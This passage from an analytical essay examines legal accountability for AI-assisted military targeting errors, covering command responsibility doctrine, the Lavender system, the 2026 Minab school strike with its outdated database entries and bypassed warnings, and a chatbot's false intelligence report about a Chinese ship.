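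Justice in Conflict points out that contributing causally to an unlawful attack does not make someone responsible without a mental element such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Cho's presumption would supply recklessness, but Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires more, so the mental standard would have to change along with the burden of proof.

### If the operator committed no crime

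Commanders can be responsible for their own decisions or for failing to control other people. Cho's proposal covers both kinds of responsibility, but they work differently when an operator honestly believed the machine's output.

*Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* describes command responsibility as responsibility for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, so an operator's honest mistake can clear the commander too. Presuming that the commander was reckless does not change this, because the operator is still not guilty of a crime.

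A prosecutor could avoid the problem by charging the commander with committing the crime through another person. The Rome Statute allows this whether or not the other person is guilty, so an operator's honest mistake would not prevent the charge. A commander who deliberately put civilians on a target list, knowing that operators would approve every name, could be convicted. But the commander must personally have the required intent and knowledge, so one who was merely careless about Lavender's errors could not be convicted on this basis.

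Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, would adapt existing law instead of creating a presumption. They want courts to treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to make sure that developers tested and corrected the software, much as they must train soldiers, and would have to intervene when it went wrong. Since commanders can't discipline software, they would discipline the people responsible for it. They would also have to look for reasonably available information, and could be guilty if they "should have known" about violations.

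This would fit a commander who ignored the problem of borrowed phones, which Lavender's users knew about. But there would still be no underlying crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no intent, so it cannot be guilty of attacking civilians any more than an honest operator can. Courts would have to hold that an unlawful attack is enough to make the commander responsible, even if nobody who carried it out was guilty. That may be a sensible reform, but it is a bigger change than calling software a subordinate suggests.

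They would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders. A court could then convict an operator who should have known that Lavender had marked the wrong man, even though Article 30 would protect the same operator from a charge of attacking civilians. Convicting the operator is hard to reconcile with their own view that designers often create automation bias. It is also odd to say that operators command a system when they have orders to accept its recommendations.

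Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal is accessory liability. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Katanga as an accessory to crimes in an attack on the village of Bogoro, because he had knowingly helped the attackers by supplying weapons and coordinating the operation. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who knowingly contribute to the use of a dangerous targeting system could be accessories to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator".

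The comparison with Katanga is weak. Katanga helped people who he knew shared a criminal purpose. Lavender has no purpose, and officers who sincerely think they are attacking militants do not have a criminal one. The comparison would work only if prosecutors could show that a group of commanders or officials meant the attacks to hit civilians. Scharf and Bazzy also hope that accessory liability would stop people from staying ignorant of how their systems work. But if liability requires a knowing contribution, people who know less are less likely to be liable. Their "should have known" standard deals with deliberate ignorance better.

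### What a reasonable commander would ask

Any test of due diligence needs a standard for how a careful commander would act. The law of armed conflict already has one, which is whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have expected an attack to cause excessive harm to civilians. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries that decision-support systems weaken the judgement this standard depends on, because they encourage commanders to treat a legal and moral question as a calculation.

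One of Dorsey's examples is a numerical limit on the civilian deaths expected from an attack. Officers who spoke to Abraham said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. The military denies approving such harm by category and says it assesses every strike individually. A general quoted by Abraham said that in the American campaign against Islamic State, the limit for a low-level commander was usually zero, and a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. A limit can protect civilians if exceeding it forces someone more senior to think about the attack, but it puts them at greater risk if officers treat every attack below it as acceptable.

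A soldier described to Dwoskin another calculation, which his unit used to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided that count by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

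Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district, half of them children without phones. If 2,400 phones are still connected, the estimate is 24% and the light is green. But if the adults who stayed have their children with them, 4,800 people are still there, almost half the population. In a building with 50 residents, the commander would expect 12 people at home when there were about 24.

A commander who saw only the green light would make an honest mistake about the number. Whether the mistake was reasonable depends on what the commander knew about the method and had time to ask. Dwoskin also reports that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. That helps to excuse a commander who had no reason to suspect an algorithm was involved, but one who knew the army was using such systems should have asked.

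Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, notes that the law almost always defines crimes of this kind by the attacker's conduct and not by the result. A high death toll therefore does not prove a crime, and a commander who asked no questions may be guilty even if few people died. According to Scharf and Bazzy, an AI tool that analysed phone calls helped Israel locate Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, in late 2023. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians, after people in the military had warned that it would destroy several apartment buildings. Scharf and Bazzy present the strike as a case of reliance on AI, but the tool seems to have been right about where Biari was, so automation bias cannot excuse the decision to accept those deaths.

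Dorsey also criticises the assumption that errors in decision-support systems matter less because a person will correct them. A commander may approve a system expecting operators to catch its mistakes, while the operators assume it is reliable because the commander approved it. A reasonable commander would find out which mistakes the operators' check could catch. By the officers' account, the check on Lavender's targets could catch a mistake only when the person marked was a woman.

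## The Minab school strike of 2026 and errors passed through many hands

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The error began with an old database entry that treated the school as part of a naval base, though critics soon suspected artificial intelligence. Many of the people who handled the target may never have seen anything to contradict the entry. Senior commanders reportedly knew their records were badly out of date and used them anyway. If so, automation bias explains only a small part of what went wrong.

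### What the Pentagon has said

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists. Even basic facts are uncertain. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and at least two missiles, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

According to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen, military analysts finished two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week, and both indicated that the United States was probably responsible. Nobody ordered the usual third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A general from outside Central Command, the headquarters running the war, led a separate inquiry and submitted a report in April. One official told CNN that the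 Pentagon intended this inquiry to replace the third stage. Other sources said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the inquiry's interview findings, so people still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly told staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months (Bloomberg, cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*,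 2026). As of early December, there was no sign that the Pentagon had released the report or disciplined anyone.

President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's results, KTNV reported in March. By late June he was saying "I don't think it was us", according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB. In July he told Fox News it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

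A United Nations fact-finding mission was much less hesitant, concluding in September that US forces had aimed a Tomahawk at the school and had committed war crimes, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Other coverage worded the finding as "grounds to believe", a lower standard than a criminal court would use. A person could also aim at a school while mistakenly believing that it is a barracks, in which case blame depends on why they believed it.

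### How the school kept its military label

The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base on one site, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes other changes visible from above: the watchtowers were gone, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were blue and pink.

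The Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still labelled the building as military when the agency passed it to Central Command. The missiles therefore seem to have hit the building they were aimed at. Officials told the Washington Post that the cause was probably an intelligence error in the target list (story also carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, and the correction never reached the people who chose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier investigation of the failure, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement,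 MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

The 2019 analyst recorded the contrary evidence, as an analyst should. If the analyst knew that the tool did not pass corrections to other systems, messaging whoever maintained the target database would have been better. But an ordinary user could reasonably assume that a correction in one military system would reach the others.

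The people who came later are harder to judge. They reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The imagery they used was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But a commercial image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Even the old imagery the reviewers used may therefore have shown a school.

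If reviewers looked at such a picture and accepted the label anyway, their error resembles automation bias, because they trusted the label over what they could see. But they may have read only the written entry, or seen nothing odd in the picture, since military bases have soccer pitches too. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, concludes from interviews with former officers that reviewers who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the target.

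A database label is also an unusual kind of machine output, because the software only stores a person's judgement. Someone had classified the building as military years earlier, correctly at the time. Trusting that label is partly like the Vincennes adviser's trust in his colleagues, though a colleague might have warned that the information was ten years old.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

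The databases did carry that information. In July three sources told CNN that senior commanders had received warnings that the intelligence on many Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", Common Dreams reported. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings were built into the platform staff used to develop targets. Two of CNN's sources said commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency".

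*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's report, describes the pressure behind that decision. Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for more targets just before the war and in its opening weeks. Analysts had no time to update every record, so they began with those for "high-level" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to American forces. Many "low-level" targets, including Minab, went onto the strike list without an update.

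This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, because the software correctly indicated that the record was unreliable and people overrode it. Their decision fits the definition of algorithm aversion, although they seem to have been in a hurry rather than distrustful.

It was sensible to check the most dangerous targets first, but the unchecked ones did not have to be hit on the same day. The military itself had ranked Minab as less urgent, and the building would still have been there a week later. A defender of the decision could reply that the opening day offered surprise, and that boats and crews would leave the base once the war began. That is a reason to attack the boats quickly, but a poor reason to hit a separate building that nobody had looked at properly for years.

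To illustrate how much work the commanders avoided, suppose 400 fixed targets had outdated records and an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare each with a recent satellite image. Twenty analysts could finish those 100 hours of work in five hours. Full vetting takes longer, and skilled people were scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, has said that even in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. Still, the choice was between a delay of hours or days and the risk of hitting a civilian site, and Shanahan thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

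Central Command reviewed its targets before the war. American doctrine also offers an optional step called target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Pentagon teams used to help commanders make sure their targets were military and draw up "no strike" lists of places such as schools (Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth cut these teams by about 90%, which removed most of another check. According to Bloomberg's September report on the inquiry, which Erfan summarises, Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike.

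A full team might not have saved the school. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so ten people checking them all would have had about 100 each. But the teams did much of their work before a war, when they had time. They also looked for schools and hospitals while most other staff looked for targets, so they would have been more likely to find the school in Minab. Albergotti notes that it even appeared in Iranian business listings.

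### What staff expected of Maven

Central Command prepared the strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system combines satellite images, radar and other data from more than 150 sources and lets staff plan a strike in one program, in minutes instead of hours. It also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to scan and summarise documents. According to reports cited by The Decoder, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

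Albergotti and Erfan disagree in their headlines about whether humans or AI were to blame. Albergotti, who blames humans, is probably right that no AI picked out the school. The base would have been on a list that the military had compiled over decades, and in March the AI tools were mainly useful for finding unknown or moving targets. But he wrote six months before Bloomberg reported that officials in the inquiry had included over-reliance on AI among the causes, alongside outdated intelligence and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline mentions only AI.

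According to those officials, some people at Central Command expected Maven to detect when the intelligence on a target was old or inconsistent, but it did not. It is unclear whether those people took the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong. If they did, this would be an omission error caused by complacency, and the closest parallel at Minab to the automation bias that psychologists have studied.

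The lack of an alert from Maven was evidence that a target's record was current only if the system could detect old records. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong because their records are old. If the system cannot detect old records, it will raise no alert about any of the 1,000, and a target without an alert is still 2% likely to be wrong. If it catches 15 of the 20 and never flags a correct target, five of the 985 targets without an alert are wrong, or about 0.5%. Anyone who relied on the lack of an alert in the mistaken belief that Maven could detect old records would have been treating it as evidence when it was none.

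Whether that would be their fault depends on where they got the idea. An officer who assumed that such an expensive system must check dates was careless, but one whose instructors had said so was relying on the army's word, as the Patriot crews did. The published accounts do not show which happened. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. If the contract also made clear that Palantir did not have these responsibilities, someone in the military knew that Maven did not check for such deficiencies and should have told the people using it.

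Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, suggests that if Maven took in the agency's old labels without checking them, it may have given an existing error "a false aura of analytical confidence". A ten-year-old entry is easy to recognize as old in a clumsy database from the 1980s, but on a modern screen, next to fresh radar data, it may look as though someone has just confirmed it. A designer could reduce this danger with little effort by showing the date of the last check beside every label.

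After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The change suggests that an automated check was feasible and that the military could have asked for one earlier. It is not an admission of fault, because a company can improve a product that already did what the customer ordered.

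The new functions could also make people less careful. Suppose that staff who examine every record catch 12 of the 20 wrong targets, so that eight get through. If Maven now catches 15 and staff examine the rest as carefully as before, only two get through. If staff stop looking because Maven does it for them, five get through, which is still fewer than eight. But if Maven catches only eight and staff stop looking, 12 get through, four more than without Maven's check. An army would need to plant false records in the system to find out which of these outcomes it is getting.

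### Could we blame the person who approved the strike?

No public account identifies this person or describes what was on the screen. The verdict depends on what he or she knew:

| What the approver knew | Fair judgement |
|---|---|
| The target had a military label, and staff had supposedly brought the records up to date | Little or no blame, because relying on the label was reasonable |
| The record was out of date, but superiors demanded the full list by a deadline | Some blame, with much more for the superiors |
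| The record was out of date, and the approver could have held the target back | Serious blame, close to recklessness |
| A recent picture showed a school, but the approver trusted the label | Substantial blame, with automation bias as possible mitigation |

CNN's sources described senior commanders who both bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, which suggests that at least some of them belong in the third row. Nothing published so far supports the fourth. If a more junior officer gave the last approval and never saw the warnings, that officer probably belongs in the first row and automation bias is irrelevant, because the officer trusted bad data with no particular reason to doubt it.

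The warnings applied to particular records and called for a particular step before anyone used them. The commanders might answer that the warnings were general, because they indicated that many records were old, not that one of the buildings was a school. General knowledge of a machine's errors is often a weak basis for blame, but here the commanders could have held back every target that carried the warning.

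The required step was also an ordinary one. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war oblige attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A good deal of checking was feasible for a fixed building visible on commercial satellite images.

Just Security doubts that anyone could be convicted of a war crime under the Rome Statute's standard, since nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. It suggests a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law. The prosecutor would have to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it. Reports of bypassed warnings, which appeared after Just Security published this, make the charge easier to prove against whoever decided to ignore the warnings, because that person could hardly claim to have been unaware of the duty.

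The charge applies only to people in uniform. Prosecutors could bring it against a targeting officer at Central Command, but not against a Palantir employee or a civilian such as Hegseth, who ordered the staffing cuts. A court-martial might convict someone fairly low in the chain of command while the people who removed the checks faced only political criticism.

There may also have been a later chance to stop the attack. Just Security describes three missiles and says that after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second then hit. Only the inquiry can establish whether someone was watching and could have called off the later missiles, or whether they were already on their way. If someone could have called them off, failing to do so would be a separate fault.

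### Blame when everyone relies on the same record

On paper, the target passed several checks. The Defense Intelligence Agency classified the building, officers at Central Command prepared the coordinates, military lawyers are supposed to review targets at each level, and a commander approved the strike. But an error can get past this many people without being hard to catch.

Extra reviewers catch more errors only if they examine the evidence themselves. Suppose four people review a target in turn, and each catches 70% of errors. If they use different evidence, so that their mistakes are independent, fewer than 1% of errors survive all four reviews. But if the last three read only what the first one wrote, 30% survive. As Just Security notes, a legal review that relied on the agency's old classification would not have exposed the mistake.

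An arrangement like this also makes everyone feel less responsible for checking. The lawyer can assume the intelligence is current, the commander can assume the lawyer would have objected, and the staff can assume Maven would have raised an alert. None of these assumptions is foolish. In *Удар США по школе в Иране*, Калинин (2026) reports that a Pentagon official who took part in the inquiry said they had been confident in their intelligence and that Minab had taught them never to be too confident. But the official's colleagues had little way of knowing that all their confidence rested on one entry.

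The people who could see the whole process were best placed to foresee, at least in outline, that some strikes would hit the wrong targets. They decided how many targets to hit on the first day, how many people would check them, and which warnings could wait. The danger was familiar long before militaries used AI for targeting. American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after reportedly relying on an outdated map. If even one in 200 records is wrong, an army that strikes 1,000 targets in a day should expect to hit five wrong ones.

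This reasoning can end up excusing everybody. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved many layers of possible mistakes. That may well be true, but an organisation that did not want to name anyone would also tend to emphasise it. Many people neglected the databases over decades, and it would be unfair to punish one of them for all of it. But specific commanders decided at a specific time to bypass the warnings, and the old failures made that decision worse, because checking matters more when the records are poor.

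So any junior staff who trusted the label or Maven have a good claim to be excused, unless it turns out that they ignored visible signs of the error. The commanders who bypassed the warnings have no such claim, though pressure from the Pentagon may lessen their fault. Those who applied the pressure and cut the civilian-harm teams share the blame even if they had never heard of Minab, because they made such an error more likely and removed people whose job was to catch it.

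### The Chinese ship

A few weeks or months later, the same military caught a serious error in time. In the spring of 2026 an intelligence report circulated among American forces, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo for the analyst using it, and they called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One source said the report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

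The analyst's mistake looks more like automation bias than most of what happened at Minab. The analyst passed on a machine's wrong answer as intelligence, which is a commission error. To call it bias, we would also need to know whether the analyst had other evidence about the cargo or could easily have found some, and CNN's story does not make this clear.

The officials who stopped the operation showed that people can catch an AI's mistake even after it has spread through an organisation and been acted on. This counts against any general argument that modern war moves too fast for checking. Checking was possible in this case because the officials had a single report to examine, its claim was startling, and boarding the wrong ship might have meant a conflict with China. The entry for Minab, by contrast, was old, unremarkable and one of more than a thousand.

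In both cases, people seem to have checked hardest where a mistake could hurt their own side. Analysts updated the records of missiles that could hit American forces, and officials looked again at a report that could have started a war with a major power. A mistake about a school threatened only the people inside it. If people allocate their attention this way, telling operators to be more sceptical of machines will do little to protect civilians. Someone needs to have the job of looking for civilians, with enough time to do it and the authority to delay a strike.

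One success is also weak evidence about how often such checks work. The error came to light late, and nobody outside the military knows how many false reports went undetected. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The ship incident supports their concern as much as it reassures, because several people had presumably accepted the report before anyone asked where it came from.

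The analyst was lucky that someone did. If the analyst skipped an easy check that would have exposed the chatbot's mistake, they were as much at fault as if the boarding had gone ahead and people had died.
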